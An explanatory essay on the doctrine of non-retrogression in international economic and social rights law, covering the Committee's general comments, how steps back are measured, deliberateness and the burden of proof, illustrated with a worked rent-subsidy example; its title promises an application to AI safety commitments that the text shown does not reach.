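# Justified retrogression tests in economic and social rights law, and whether they could govern weakened AI safety commitments

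## The Covenant's duty to make progress and the rule against going backwards

In economic and social rights law, a retrogressive measure is a state act that reduces people's existing protection or enjoyment of a right. Examples include repealing a law that guaranteed social housing and introducing fees for schooling that used to be free. International law treats such measures as breaches unless the state can justify them, so the government, rather than the people harmed, must provide the reasons and evidence.

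Lawyers call the rule against going backwards the doctrine of non-retrogression. Its main source is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, which the General Assembly adopted on 16 December 1966 and entered into force on 3 January 1976. The Covenant covers work, social security, food, housing, health, education and cultural life. A companion treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, covers matters such as free speech and fair trial. The ISHR's *The UN's Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* counts 171 countries as parties to the economic and social Covenant. The United States is not a party.

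### Who interprets the Covenant

The drafters of the Covenant left its supervision to the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of member states. In 1985 ECOSOC passed the work to a new 18-member Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which Refworld's *About UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (CESCR)* describes as a body of independent experts.

According to Refworld, states must report to the Committee within two years of joining the Covenant and every five years after that. After examining a report, the Committee publishes its criticisms and recommendations as "concluding observations".

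Individuals can complain to the Committee about a state under the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty of 2008. The Protocol has been in force since 5 May 2013, but it applies only to states that have joined, and GI-ESCR, an advocacy organisation, counted 26 of them in April 2021. Spain and Portugal have joined, but the United Kingdom has not signed, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. In 2022, the Committee reviewed only 12 state reports and decided only three individual complaints on their merits, according to ECOSOC's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*.

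Most of the law on retrogression comes from general comments, in which the Committee sets out how it reads the treaty, rather than from reports or complaints. The International Commission of Jurists (2014), a lawyers' organisation, describes general comments as dealing with the "meaning and application" of the treaties, and ECOSOC's summary lists them under "authoritative guidance". They do not bind states as the Covenant does, and disputing one does not itself breach the treaty. In practice they carry weight because the Committee judges reports and complaints by them and national courts sometimes borrow from them. The Covenant contains no article on going backwards, and every formulation of the retrogression test has the same status as the general comments.

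### What states have promised

In article 2(1) of the Covenant, each state undertakes "to take steps", "to the maximum of its available resources", with the aim of "achieving progressively the full realization" of the rights. The Committee explained these phrases in *General comment No. 3* (1990), which is still the starting point for arguments about them.

Progressive realisation is the duty to move towards full enjoyment of the rights over time. The Committee accepted that most countries could not secure every right quickly. It contrasted this duty with the one in the civil and political Covenant, which requires states to respect and ensure rights at once. But states must still move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible", and some duties apply from the first day. A state may not discriminate in how it delivers the rights, and it must begin within a reasonably short time to take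 steps that are "deliberate, concrete and targeted".

How much effort a state owes depends on its maximum available resources, so a rich state and a poor one can both comply while providing very different levels of hospital care. The Committee counts foreign aid, along with the state's own money, as part of those resources. A recession does not suspend the duty, and the Committee wrote that even under severe resource constraints a state can and must protect vulnerable people through relatively cheap, targeted programmes.

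The Committee also expects every state, whatever its wealth, to secure an essential level of each right, known as the minimum core. If any significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic schooling, the state is on the face of it in breach. The Committee reasoned that without this minimum the Covenant would lose most of its purpose. Under the 1990 comment, a state could still plead poverty, but only if it showed that it had made every effort to give these minimum duties priority.

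### From a duty to advance to a rule about retreat

Gómez Isa (2015), in *The Reversibility of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in Crisis Context*, observes that the rule against regression is based on the progressive character of these rights, even though that character is often used as an excuse for doing little. A state must approach full realisation as fast as its means allow, and a measure that lowers people's enjoyment of a right takes the state further from that goal. If governments could take such measures at will, a state could expand a programme one year and abolish it the next without having to explain why. The Committee had warned against reading progressive realisation as "depriving the obligation of all meaningful content", and letting states reverse progress freely would have that effect.

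By the same reasoning, the rule cannot be a flat ban. Article 2(1) ties the duty to available resources, and a drought or a banking collapse can leave a government unable to pay for what it paid for last year, even with its best effort. A government may also have good reason to move money from one right to another, for example by closing a half-empty school to keep a clinic open. Because governments have a duty to make progress, they must explain any step backwards in terms that fit their original promise.

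The minimum core is meant to be the same everywhere, while *Unwinding retrogression* (Warwick, 2019) describes the rule against retrogression as tying states to what they have already achieved. Oddly, a country with generous pensions must therefore justify trimming them, even if its pensioners would remain far better off than those of a neighbour that never paid much. The neighbour must still make progress and meet the minimum core, but the rule against retrogression protects what people have gained and does not measure fairness between countries.

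A group of experts came close to the rule before the Committee did. In June 1986, 29 of them, including four members of the newly created Committee, met in Maastricht and agreed on principles for interpreting the Covenant. The Dutch government sent the text to the UN, which issued it as a Commission on Human Rights document, *The Limburg Principles on the Implementation of the International Covenant* (1987). Under Principle 72, a state violates the Covenant if, among other things, it "deliberately retards or halts the progressive realization of a right", unless the Covenant permits the limitation or the state does so because of a lack of resources or force majeure (an overwhelming event outside its control).

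Principle 72 of the Limburg Principles covers slowing down and stopping progress. It does not mention reversing it, though a state that may not deliberately halt progress can hardly be free to reverse it. Like the later doctrine, the principle combines a prohibition with a list of excuses, but it does not settle who must prove the excuse. Warwick calls the Limburg Principles influential but not binding, and Gómez Isa describes them as a guide for the Committee in its first years, including when it drafted the 1990 comment.

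That comment addresses retrogression in one sentence, at the end of paragraph 9. The Committee wrote that "any deliberately retrogressive measures" would call for "the most careful consideration" and would have to be "fully justified" against two standards. The first is the totality of the rights in the Covenant, so a government defending a cut to housing has to point to what the cut does for the Covenant's rights taken together. The second is the full use of the maximum available resources, so a government citing lack of money has to have used the money it could get. The University of Nottingham's *Episode 5* (2017), a teaching transcript on retrogression, interprets this to mean that a government cannot justify such measures merely by appealing to scarcity, fiscal discipline or savings.

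This sentence is easy to overread. Warwick counted 47 words in it, compared with 255 on the minimum core in the next paragraph. He thinks that on its own it reads as little more than "a set of stern words" to states that were slow to make progress. The Committee did not return to it for nine years.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights returned to the subject in 1999, in General Comment 13 on the right to education. Paragraph 45 sets "a strong presumption of impermissibility" against retrogressive measures, for education and for the other rights in the Covenant. It gives the state "the burden of proving" that it acted only after careful consideration of "all alternatives", which the 1990 sentence did not mention. As in 1990, the state must also justify the measures by reference to the totality of Covenant rights and the full use of its maximum available resources. The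 only authority the Committee cited for paragraph 45 was paragraph 9 of its own 1990 comment.

The presumption is therefore the Committee's construction, and a state can fairly object that neither article 2(1) nor the 1990 sentence contains one. But the Committee probably only made explicit what a duty to justify already involves, since the state that chose the measure is the obvious one to justify it. Paragraph 10 of the 1990 comment, on the minimum core, had already required a state that blamed a lack of resources to "demonstrate" its efforts. By Warwick's count, nearly every general comment since 1999 has included the doctrine, though its wording has varied across nine versions.

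### The test in order

Without those variations, the test has five steps. The Right to Education Initiative offers a simple case for working through them, in which a state that has provided free secondary schooling introduces fees.

1. Was there a step back? This is a comparison between the position before the measure and the position after it. Pupils had a right to a free place and now they do not, so the answer here is easy. It is harder when the law stays the same and services quietly get worse.
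2. Who must justify it? The state. Parents do not have to prove that the fees were unnecessary. The government has to show that they were justified, and if its evidence is thin it should lose.
3. Do the conditions hold? Under the 1999 wording, the government must show that it seriously considered alternatives (a smaller fee, a tax, a saving elsewhere), that the fees are justified in the light of all the Covenant rights, and that it was making full use of its resources. The Committee has since added to the list, notably in General Comment 19 on social security and in a 2012 letter to states about austerity.
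4. Who decides? At the international level, the Committee does, when it examines a report or a complaint. The Limburg experts had left the choice of means to each state, subject to review by ECOSOC. In 1990 the Committee claimed the "ultimate determination" of whether a state had taken all appropriate measures. In some countries a national court can also decide, usually under its own constitution.
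5. What follows? If the justification fails, the fees are a breach of the Covenant. The Committee cannot strike them down. It can criticise them in concluding observations or, on a complaint under the Optional Protocol, issue its "views" with recommendations, to which the state must reply in writing within six months. A constitutional court may be able to annul the law.

National judges often handle the third step through proportionality review, which asks whether a measure suits its aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the harm it does outweighs the benefit. Suppose the manager of a block of flats permanently locks the shared courtyard because of noise at night. This suits the aim because it stops the noise, but locking the courtyard only from ten in the evening would stop it just as well, so the permanent closure is not the mildest measure that works. If the only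 problem was one party last summer, even the evening closure may do the block's forty families more harm than good.

The Committee's 1990 sentence, in paragraph 9 of General Comment No. 3, does not mention proportionality. The Limburg Principles do, but for restrictions on trade union rights, which must meet a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportional to that aim. The 2012 letter brought proportionality into the Committee's own treatment of cuts. The proportionality and paragraph 9 tests overlap a good deal but are not identical. Under proportionality, a court may accept balancing the budget as a legitimate aim and weigh the cut against it, whereas paragraph 9 requires the government to justify the cut by reference to the rights in the Covenant.

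### A presumption, not a ban

People often call the rule against going backwards "the prohibition of retrogression", as do some government reports to the Committee, but the label is misleading. Warwick compared all the versions of the rule and found none that would prevent every reduction in the enjoyment of rights. According to the Nottingham transcript, backward steps may be unavoidable in a natural disaster, armed conflict or economic emergency, and not every austerity measure is an impermissible backward step. A government has a defence if it can show that it had less to spend, looked hard for other ways to save and protected the Covenant's rights as well as it could.

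The rule against going backwards is closest to absolute when it protects the minimum core, the essential level of each right. Gómez Isa concludes from the Committee's later comments, especially its 2002 comment on the right to water, that a state may never take a retrogressive measure that pushes people below that level. He finds the same conclusion in the International Commission of Jurists' *Maastricht Guidelines on Violations of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1997), which a second meeting of experts drew up ten years after Limburg. This is stricter than the 1990 comment, which let a state excuse a failure to meet the core if it had truly exhausted its means.

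## What counts as a retrogressive measure

Courtis (2009), in *Standards to Make ESC Rights Justiciable*, treats the test's first step, a before-and-after comparison, as familiar work for lawyers. Criminal courts compare old and new statutes so that the defendant gets the benefit of the milder one, and labour courts compare statutes with collective agreements to find the clause that favours the worker. It is harder to know what to compare for economic and social rights, because a government can shrink a right by amending a law, by spending less under an unchanged law, or by doing nothing while more people come to need help.

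### Steps back in law and in fact

Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis (2014), in *Two steps forward, no steps back*, separate normative from empirical retrogression. According to Warwick, this builds partly on an earlier essay by Courtis (2006), in *Ni un paso atrás* ("Not one step back"). Normative retrogression is a step back in legal guarantees. Courtis's 2009 definition covers any measure that "suppresses, restricts or limits" what legislation already entitles people to. Empirical retrogression is a step back in what people actually enjoy, whether or not the law has changed. In Warwick's example of social housing, the retrogression is normative if parliament repeals the law that guarantees it, and empirical if the law stays the same but need grows until there are too few homes.

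A lawyer can show a normative step back mainly by comparing the old law with the new one. In 2002, Portugal's Constitutional Tribunal held unconstitutional a statute that raised the minimum age for a guaranteed minimum income from 18 to 25. Anyone who compared it with the old statute could see who had lost the benefit.

The comparison is less mechanical when one scheme replaces another. Argentine workers with a health and safety claim could once either take a fixed sum without proving fault or sue for full compensation and prove negligence. A 1995 law replaced this with an insurance scheme and removed the right to sue. In the *Aquino* case of 2004, the Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because it deliberately restricted the right to full compensation. A defender of the law might have asked the judges to compare the schemes as wholes, since an insurance scheme could in principle reach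 more injured workers. Whether a court finds retrogression can therefore depend on whether it compares single entitlements or whole schemes. *Examen de los estándares aplicados para la determinación de regresividad de derechos* (2026) argues more broadly that comparing the earlier law with the later one misses elements particular to social rights and leaves the court with an incomplete assessment.

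Even so, comparing texts has practical advantages. A parliamentary committee can do it while a bill is still a draft, before anyone has lost anything. The comparison also catches symbolic losses, such as the repeal of a guarantee that few people had used.

Empirical retrogression takes much more work to prove. Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis call for comprehensive evidence and careful monitoring over time. In the housing example, Warwick expects a claimant to need figures on the growth in need and on waiting lists, and perhaps evidence of whether the people on those lists found somewhere else to live. The claimant must then connect the shortage to something the government did or failed to do. All this costs money, and a government has little reason to collect embarrassing data, so campaign groups tend to pay for the work while the losses continue. The Committee found empirical retrogression in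 housing in *Ben Djazia and Bellili v Spain* (2017), but Warwick considers that an easy case because one complainant had twelve years of failed applications for social housing.

Retrogression is easier to prove in law than in practice, which gives claimants a reason to present every loss as a legal one. In 2012 the Committee criticised Spain for raising university tuition fees, which it said put access at risk for disadvantaged students. The step back in law is obvious, but showing one in practice would have taken several years of data on who stopped going to university, plus proof that the fees were the reason. Warwick worries that people whose losses are too brief, mild or scattered to prove will be overlooked, while a law that nobody ever enforced could still count as retrogression.

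He suggests that the Committee accept forecasts and the testimony of those affected more readily. A finding of retrogression only opens the question of justification, so if a forecast is wrong, the government will usually just have to defend a measure it could have defended anyway.

### Budgets and policies

Warwick also doubts that legislation deserves special treatment. He proposes sorting cases into retrogressive measures and retrogressive effects. Measures are the state's inputs, such as laws, policies and budgets. Effects are the documentable outcomes that people experience. An assessor may then judge any measure on paper if the documents allow it, and the category of effects remains for harms that were harder to foresee. This fits the Committee's vocabulary, since its comment on social security refers to "strategies, policies and programmes" as well as legislation.

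A budget cut does not always reduce people's enjoyment of a right. If the price of a medicine halves, a health service can spend less on it and treat just as many patients. Similarly, a repeal may look retrogressive until one reads the statute that replaced it. Warwick limits his claim to drastic cuts that nothing in the context explains, where he thinks it would be "perverse" to wait for the damage. He does not say how large a cut has to be, and he accepts that some non-legal measures cannot be judged on paper.

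### One subsidy, several baselines

Suppose a law provides a rent subsidy for poor households and tells an agency to share out whatever fund parliament votes. The fund is 30 million a month and 100,000 households qualify, so each receives 300. The next year 120,000 qualify. Parliament votes 30 million again, and the average falls to 250. (If the law had promised each household 300, paying 250 would simply be unlawful, and the households could rely on the law itself.)

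Nobody has amended the law, so comparing old and new law would not reveal a step back. Bank statements would show an empirical step back after a few months. On Warwick's approach the budget is itself a measure, so anyone with the forecast of claimants can identify the step back on the day of the vote by dividing 30 million by 120,000.

Whether a measure is a step back, and how large a step, depends on the baseline, the earlier level used for comparison. The table adds two assumptions, that rents rose by 10 per cent over the year and that the average subsidy had once reached 340.

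| Baseline | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total monthly spending | 30 million | 30 million | None |
| Households helped | 100,000 | 120,000 | Up 20% |
| Average per claimant | 300 | 250 | Down 17% |
| Average per claimant, adjusted for rents | 300 | about 227 | Down 24% |
| Average in the best earlier year | 340 | 250 | Down 26% |

A finance ministry would naturally choose total spending as its measure, but that figure doesn't account for need or prices. After the rise in rents, the same 30 million pays for only as much housing as 27.3 million did before.

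The average per claimant is closer to what the rule protects, since people hold these rights individually. The reason the number of claimants rose also matters. If a recession pushed 20,000 more households into poverty, need grew and the state did not respond. If parliament instead widened the rules to admit 20,000 households that had always been poor but had never received anything, existing recipients would lose 5 million a month and the newcomers would gain the same amount. That is still a step back for existing recipients, but the government has a much better explanation for it. Paying every household 300 would have cost 36 million a month.

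Using the best year as the baseline gives the strongest protection. A 1984 judgment of Portugal's Constitutional Tribunal gives this approach some support. The Tribunal refused to let the state abolish its national health service, reasoning that once the state had carried out a constitutional task, it could not undo the result. But that case concerned the existence of an institution, which is very different from treating the highest past spending as a minimum. A government that expected such a rule would hesitate to offer generous temporary help in an emergency.

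Belgium's Court of Arbitration, its constitutional court at the time, read article 23 of the constitution as having a "standstill" effect, which forbids any significant reduction in the protection that legislation offered when the article came into force. If the subsidy had stood at 240 on that date, a later cut from 300 to 250 would be allowed. This fixed baseline is easy to apply, but it leaves later improvements unprotected.

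The Committee's 1990 sentence does not specify a baseline year or a unit of measurement. The real value each claimant received shortly before the measure seems the most defensible baseline, because it reflects what people had and lost. But it can miss gradual losses. A subsidy that shrinks by 2 per cent a year loses about 18 per cent over ten years, although no single year's cut looks serious. An assessor therefore needs to look at several years as well as the latest one, which is also why Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis want long-term monitoring.

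### What has to be deliberate

The 1990 sentence concerns "deliberately retrogressive measures", and Nolan points out that the Committee has never explained how these differ from retrogressive measures that are not deliberate. Warwick identifies two possible meanings of "deliberately": the government intended to adopt a measure that turned out to be retrogressive, or it intended the measure to be retrogressive.

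The wording favours the stricter view, that the backsliding itself must be deliberate, because "deliberately" qualifies "retrogressive". Warwick finds the same view in the Limburg Principles and in Magdalena Sepúlveda's 2003 book on the Covenant, which describes a step backward as the result of an "intentional decision". Several later scholars cite that passage with approval. In 2023 the Global Campus of Human Rights, a network of universities, reported an apparent consensus that both the measure and the backsliding must be deliberate.

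Warwick also argues from the rest of the test. A state defending a measure must show that it considered the measure carefully, and a carefully considered measure is always deliberate. If it were enough that the state meant to adopt the measure, deliberateness would count against the government at one stage and in its favour at another. This seems less of a problem than he suggests, because deliberateness decides whether the test applies, while care helps to decide whether the state passes it.

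On the other side, a tenant who loses 50 a month is equally worse off whether or not the minister intended the loss. It is also easier to prove that a government meant to pass a law or a budget than that it meant to cause the loss, because a state consists of many departments with different aims. If only the measure has to be deliberate, very little is excluded, because international law attributes even the acts of junior officials to the state. The exclusions are mostly losses that follow from no measure at all, such as a rise in rents that the government did nothing to cause.

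If a government must intend a measure's retrogressive effect as well as the measure itself, far fewer measures fall under the test. Warwick's example is British austerity from 2009 onwards. Governments plainly meant to pass the cuts, but they argued that the cuts were justified and even disputed that they did harm, and no public evidence showed that they intended to lower living standards. A government in that position could avoid the test by denying the intention, without ever having to justify the policy. The denial would be even more useful because the Committee has not settled who must prove deliberateness.

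Warwick describes the stricter view as requiring evidence of "malign intent", but Sepúlveda's phrase does not seem to need that much. A minister who cuts pensions to keep clinics open has decided that pensioners will receive less, but wishes them no harm. Under a workable middle position, a measure would count as deliberate if the government knew, or should have known, that it would reduce people's enjoyment of a right. Warwick mentions relevant evidence, such as a campaign group's warning to a minister or an objection during a parliamentary debate, but leaves open whether it would be enough. In the rent example, if parliament had a forecast of 120,000 claimants when it voted, it knowingly chose 250. If the forecast was 100,000 and a large employer closed in March, the original vote was not a deliberate step back, but refusing to top up the fund after the new claims arrived would be. Including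 what the government should have known removes its incentive to avoid making a forecast.

The dispute hardly matters for openly hostile repeals. The Global Campus's main example is the 2023 programme of Vox, a Spanish far-right party that proposed to abolish laws on gender violence, abortion and trans rights. A government that carried out such a programme would already have announced its intention.

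### Standing still

If the fund, the rents and the number of claimants all stay the same for ten years while the country grows much richer, nobody has lost anything, but the state has made none of the progress it has a duty to make. In a 2019 article, Warwick says only that the doctrine "perhaps" covers stagnation.

What counts as a retrogressive measure depends on how one understands the rule against retrogression. *Finding the Essence of Non-Retrogression* (Warwick, 2025) sorts the Committee's many versions of the rule into four models. *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* (2025) counts ten versions. In the "component" model, retrogression just means failing to progress as quickly and effectively as the Covenant requires, so ten years of inaction would count. In the "corollary" model, it is roughly the opposite of progress, which more naturally means that something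 has got worse. The "composite" model builds the rule from several Covenant duties, and the "un-coupled" model treats it as a new obligation that the Covenant's articles do not fully explain. Neither of these last two models settles whether a failure to progress is enough or something must get worse.

Claimants have a practical reason to prefer the wider meaning. According to the SLSA, the British association for socio-legal studies, most of the comparative case law concerns the duty to respect rights and, to a lesser extent, the rule against retrogression. Cases on progressive realisation itself are less common. One consideration Casla (2025) lists for anyone planning to sue over progressive realisation is whether the claim can be framed as a breach of an immediate duty, such as the duty to take steps or not to discriminate. Treating stagnation as retrogression would serve a similar purpose.

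Counting stagnation as retrogression would also oblige a state to justify every programme it had left alone, and comparing before and after would no longer serve a purpose. It seems better to treat true stagnation as a possible breach of the duty to progress. Much of what governments call standing still is actually a decline, as with the 30 million fund, which did not change even though the tenants ended up with less.

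### Promises that a government withdraws

Suppose the government announces an extra 6 million a month to bring the average back to 300, then cancels it before the agency receives any money. Warwick agrees with Rory O'Connell and colleagues that withdrawing promised funding before allocating it "may constitute a retrogressive measure", but he thinks only a paper-based claim could realistically succeed. No household's income falls on the day the funding is cancelled, so there is almost no evidence of reduced enjoyment.

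The baseline is hard to set when a government withdraws a promise it has not yet fulfilled. Nobody yet enjoys the promised protection, and if every announcement were binding, ministers would announce less. How firm the promise was should therefore matter. An agency can plan around an allocation in an enacted budget, and households can reasonably expect the money to be spent, but a line in a campaign speech doesn't justify the same reliance.

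### One person's loss

An individual can also lose heavily when the population as a whole does not, as happened in *Five Pensioners v Peru* (2003). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided the case under the American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty separate from the Covenant. Five retired employees of Peru's banking regulator had pensions that rose with the salaries of staff in their old posts. In 1992 the state reduced the pensions, and a decree imposed a much lower cap. The Inter-American Commission, which brought the case, put the new pensions at about a fifth of the old ones. Peruvian courts ordered the state to pay in full, but it took almost eight years to carry out the 1994 judgments.

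The Court found that Peru had violated the rights to property and to judicial protection. The Commission had also argued that the pension cut was an unjustified setback under article 26, the American Convention's own duty of progressive development. The Court declined to rule on that point. It held that progress should be measured by the "growing coverage" of economic, social and cultural rights across the entire population, with regard to social equity, and that five pensioners did not necessarily represent the general situation.

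The Court's measure makes some sense. Peru maintained that the five pensioners were receiving considerably more than others in the country, and cutting unusually good pensions may reveal little about how a society treats its elderly. But coverage measures whether a country has advanced, and a country can extend pensions to a million new people while taking them away from five others. The five had also lost their benefits by decree, so the Court could have compared the rules before and after. The rent subsidy might even count as progress by the Court's measure, because it reaches 20,000 more households.

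The UN Committee cannot easily avoid the problem, since it hears complaints from individuals. Warwick thinks it remains to be seen whether the Committee could find a violation in one person's case while accepting that there was no general one. A sensible approach would be to treat the individual's loss as enough to require a justification from the state, and to consider the wider effects as part of that justification. If an agency removed one family's subsidy under a new rule and used the money to house three others, it would have to explain why that family had to bear the loss.

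## The presumption against retrogression and the burden of proof

In most legal disputes, whoever alleges a breach has to prove it. A tenant who sues her landlord over a broken boiler must show that it stopped working and that the lease made him responsible for repairs, and she loses if the court cannot tell who is right. Someone who complains of retrogression has to prove only that the state took a step back. The state must then show that it had good enough reasons, and it loses if it cannot.

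A presumption is a conclusion that a court or committee draws from a proven fact unless the other side disproves it. Here the proven fact is the step back, and the conclusion is a breach of the Covenant. Warwick describes the Committee's position as a strong presumption that the state can rebut, and finds that the Committee has done little to explain how this works in practice.

### What the complainant still has to prove

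Suppose a household complains to the Committee under the Optional Protocol about the rent subsidy that fell from an average of 300 a month to 250. The Committee can reject a complaint that is manifestly unfounded, and Spain asked it to do so in *Ben Djazia and Bellili*, the 2017 housing case. The Committee refused because the family had "sufficiently substantiated" its claims, according to the UN text of the decision. The Committee may also decline a case if the complainant suffered no clear disadvantage, but it treats this power as discretionary and does not require every complainant to prove disadvantage. A household with two payment notices should easily avoid rejection on either ground.

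The household must then prove that the step back occurred. Warwick calls this allocation understandable, and it is hard to see an alternative. If the state had to disprove every allegation of decline, anyone could make a government defend any policy by claiming that things had got worse. But the complainant does not have to prove claims that the state leaves unanswered. In the Spanish case, the Committee noted that Spain did not contest the family's account of sleeping in their car for four days.

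Payment notices or an amended statute will usually be enough to prove a step back. When a loss appears only in statistics, a step back is harder to prove if the ministry keeps no figures, and the burden may never shift to the state. If it did shift, the lack of figures would hurt the ministry, since it would have nothing to justify itself with. The Committee could reduce the advantage of keeping no figures by inferring a step back when a complainant has credible signs of one and the state cannot or will not supply the data.

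### Who has to answer which question

Warwick breaks the Committee's sentence in General Comment 3 (1990) into five questions. The table compares them with General Comment 13 on education (1999) and General Comment 19 on social security (2007), in which the Committee said more about who must prove what.

| Question | General Comment 3 | General Comment 13 | General Comment 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the measure a step back (or a standstill)? | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned |
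| Is the state using the maximum of its available resources? | Unassigned | State | State |
| Did the state act deliberately? | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned |
| Did it consider the measure carefully? | Unassigned | State | State |
| Do the Covenant rights as a whole justify the measure? | Unassigned | State | State |

In 1990 the Committee wrote that retrogressive measures would need justification, but did not say who had to provide it. Warwick surmises that the burden would in practice fall to the complainant, who has an interest in showing the breach. The complainant could use ministers' speeches and legislation to show that a measure was deliberate. But she would also have to prove that a ministry did not consider the measure carefully, which is hard to do without access to its internal deliberations. Since 1999 the Committee has instead expected the state to prove that it considered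 the measure carefully.

General Comment 19 keeps the five questions and adds six factors, including whether the people affected took part in the decision and whether there was an independent review. On Warwick's reading, the Committee specifically assigned the state the burden of proving every element except the step back and its deliberateness. In principle, the additions should help complainants, because a measure that survives all five questions can still fail on the factors. Warwick doubts that they help in practice. The Committee seldom goes through the questions in order, and he thinks the questions have become only a preliminary to a general weighing of the six factors.

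A general weighing also makes the burden of proof less useful to the complainant. A state that must prove every element loses if it fails to prove one. If the Committee weighs everything together, a state that cannot show any real consultation may still win on its other evidence.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights did not specify in any of the three comments who must prove that a measure was deliberate, and the wording of General Comment 13 makes this omission awkward. It sets out a presumption against "any retrogressive measures" but gives the state the burden of proof only "if any deliberately retrogressive measures are taken". On a literal reading, the complainant has to prove that the state acted deliberately before the state has to prove anything. Warwick expects that claimants or the Committee itself will have to establish deliberateness.

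The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights left out the word "deliberately" when it explained how it would handle individual complaints. *An Evaluation of the Obligation to Take Steps* (2007), a statement the Committee adopted while states were still negotiating the Optional Protocol, places the burden of proof on the state whenever it takes retrogressive steps or fails to take any steps (para. 9). Read literally, the paragraph covers retrogressive steps whether or not they were deliberate. But General Comment 19, which the Committee adopted at its next session, still refers to deliberate measures, so it would be risky for a complainant to rely on the omission.

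If deliberateness remains part of the test, the burden could reasonably shift in two stages. The complainant would first show that the government had a forecast or warning, or could easily have obtained one. The government would then have to explain why it did not foresee the loss.

### Producing evidence and persuading

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

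Suppose the household in the rent example has proved its loss, and the ministry responds with a memo written before the budget vote. According to the memo, keeping the average at 300 would have cost another 6 million a month, and officials considered taking the money from a reserve fund but decided to keep the fund for flood repairs. The household then produces a report by an economist, who calculates that the reserve could have paid for both. The Committee reads the two documents and cannot decide which is right.

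If the state has only the burden of production, the memo satisfies it. The household must then convince the Committee that the state was wrong. It cannot do so, and it loses. If the state has the burden of persuasion, the Committee finds on the same evidence that the state breached the Covenant.

Warwick reports that the Committee gives no guidance on whether states carry the burden of production, the burden of persuasion or some mixture. He thinks the Committee's general comments imply that the state should bear the risk of failing to persuade, but that in practice individuals and civil society groups have borne it. The Committee's wording supports his reading of the comments. It refers to a burden of "proving" and to a "strong" presumption, and a presumption would not be strong if a state could rebut it merely by producing some evidence.

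The division also works less neatly in human rights cases than in a dispute about a boiler. Evidence can settle how much money the reserve held, but whether flood repairs should come before rents is a judgement that evidence alone can't settle. Warwick notes that courts in many settings have been vague about whether the burden of proof applies to facts, to law or to both, and the Committee has not said which. When the burden applies to a judgement, it mainly determines how far the reviewer defers to the state's view.

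Another gap concerns the Optional Protocol's inquiry procedure, under which the Committee can look into a situation itself, with no complainant whose case the state must answer. Warwick thinks an inquiry into retrogression could draw the Committee into proving or disproving it.

### How closely the Committee should look

The Committee has varied its wording of the presumption. In different comments it has called retrogressive measures "prohibited", or written that states "should in principle" not take them. According to Warwick, even the usual phrase, "strong presumption of impermissibility", could mean either that the state needs especially good evidence or that the reviewer should give the state's reasons very little deference.

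Courtis describes the standard as "heightened scrutiny", which comes closer to the second meaning. Courts vary in how strictly they review whether a measure suits its aim. Under a deferential test, a court accepts any plausible link between the two, while under a strict test it examines the government's reasons and the alternatives available.

The best argument for the strict approach comes from Colombia's Constitutional Court, whose cases Courtis summarises. The court reasoned that a step back logically breaches the state's duty to advance, so it deserves closer examination than an ordinary policy choice. A government that chooses between two ways of expanding health care keeps its promise either way, so judges have little reason to interfere, but if it withdraws health care, the promise gives them a reason to ask why. The court has used heightened scrutiny to strike down retrogressive laws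 on pensions, health coverage, education and worker protection.

But governments can pass the test. In January 2004, the same court upheld a law that weakened workers' protection against dismissal. It accepted that reducing unemployment was an imperative goal, and found that the measure was proportionate and that the legislature had considered it carefully and looked at alternatives.

Courts can require a state to justify withdrawing a benefit without applying heightened scrutiny. Courtis also describes an Argentine case in which the Ministry of Health had excluded some treatments for multiple sclerosis from the compulsory health insurance plan. Argentina's Supreme Court applied an ordinary reasonableness standard and struck down the exclusion. It followed the attorney general, who found that the state had offered no reasonable justification for dropping cover that patients already had.

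### Reasons for and against shifting the burden

The burden shifts mainly because the state knows more than the complainant. Warwick points to this gap in information and to the large teams of analysts that states often employ. In the rent example, the ministry has the forecasts, the accounts of the reserve fund and the minutes of any meeting at which officials rejected other options, while the household has only its bank statements. If the household had to prove that the cut was unjustified, the government could win by withholding its records.

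The shift should also encourage governments to compare options before they cut and to write the comparison down, because they expect to have to show their reasoning. This may prevent some bad cuts. But the incentive depends on the chance that somebody will ask for the reasoning, which for many states is small.

The usual objection to shifting the burden of proof is that elected governments decide how to spend public money. According to the UN Human Rights Council's record of the Protocol negotiations, Canada and the United States argued that bodies could hardly adjudicate these rights without interfering in governments' decisions about resources. Courtis's general answer is that judges already review legislation in this way when it restricts civil and political rights, and he sees no reason they cannot do the same for social rights.

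That answer is a better defence of review in general than of a burden of persuasion. The Committee's members are elected by UN member states, not voters, and in the reserve fund dispute they would be ruling against a parliament because they were *unsure* whether it was wrong. The objection is much weaker if the state only has to produce a serious explanation, because parliament then decides the close cases. A burden of persuasion on matters of fact, with more deference on matters of judgement, seems a fair compromise. The state has the accounts, so it can reasonably lose when they are unclear, but it has no special knowledge of the right answer on floods and rents.

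A second objection is that states would have to prove a negative. General Comment 13 requires the most careful consideration of "all alternatives", and the alternatives to any cut are endless, since the missing 6 million could come from any tax or other budget line. In a 2014 report to the UN Human Rights Council, a rapporteur similarly wrote that a state that pleads poverty must show that it is "truly unable rather than unwilling" to meet its obligations.

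A government cannot prove that there was no better option anywhere, but it can prove which options it examined and why it rejected them, and it can respond to specific alternatives that the complainant names. In its 2007 statement, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights set some limits on the inquiry by listing what it would consider when a state blames a lack of resources. The list includes points on which a state can produce evidence, such as the country's level of development, whether it is in recession, whether it looked for low-cost options and whether it turned down foreign help without sufficient reason.

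The argument from information is weaker for poor countries. During the Protocol negotiations, Nigeria stressed that adjudication would be difficult for developing states because the rights depend on available resources. A small finance ministry may have few analysts and poor records, and a well-funded international campaign group may know more than the ministry does. Considering a country's level of development helps if the Committee adjusts the quality of evidence it expects as well as the level of spending.

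### Whether reasonableness softens the presumption

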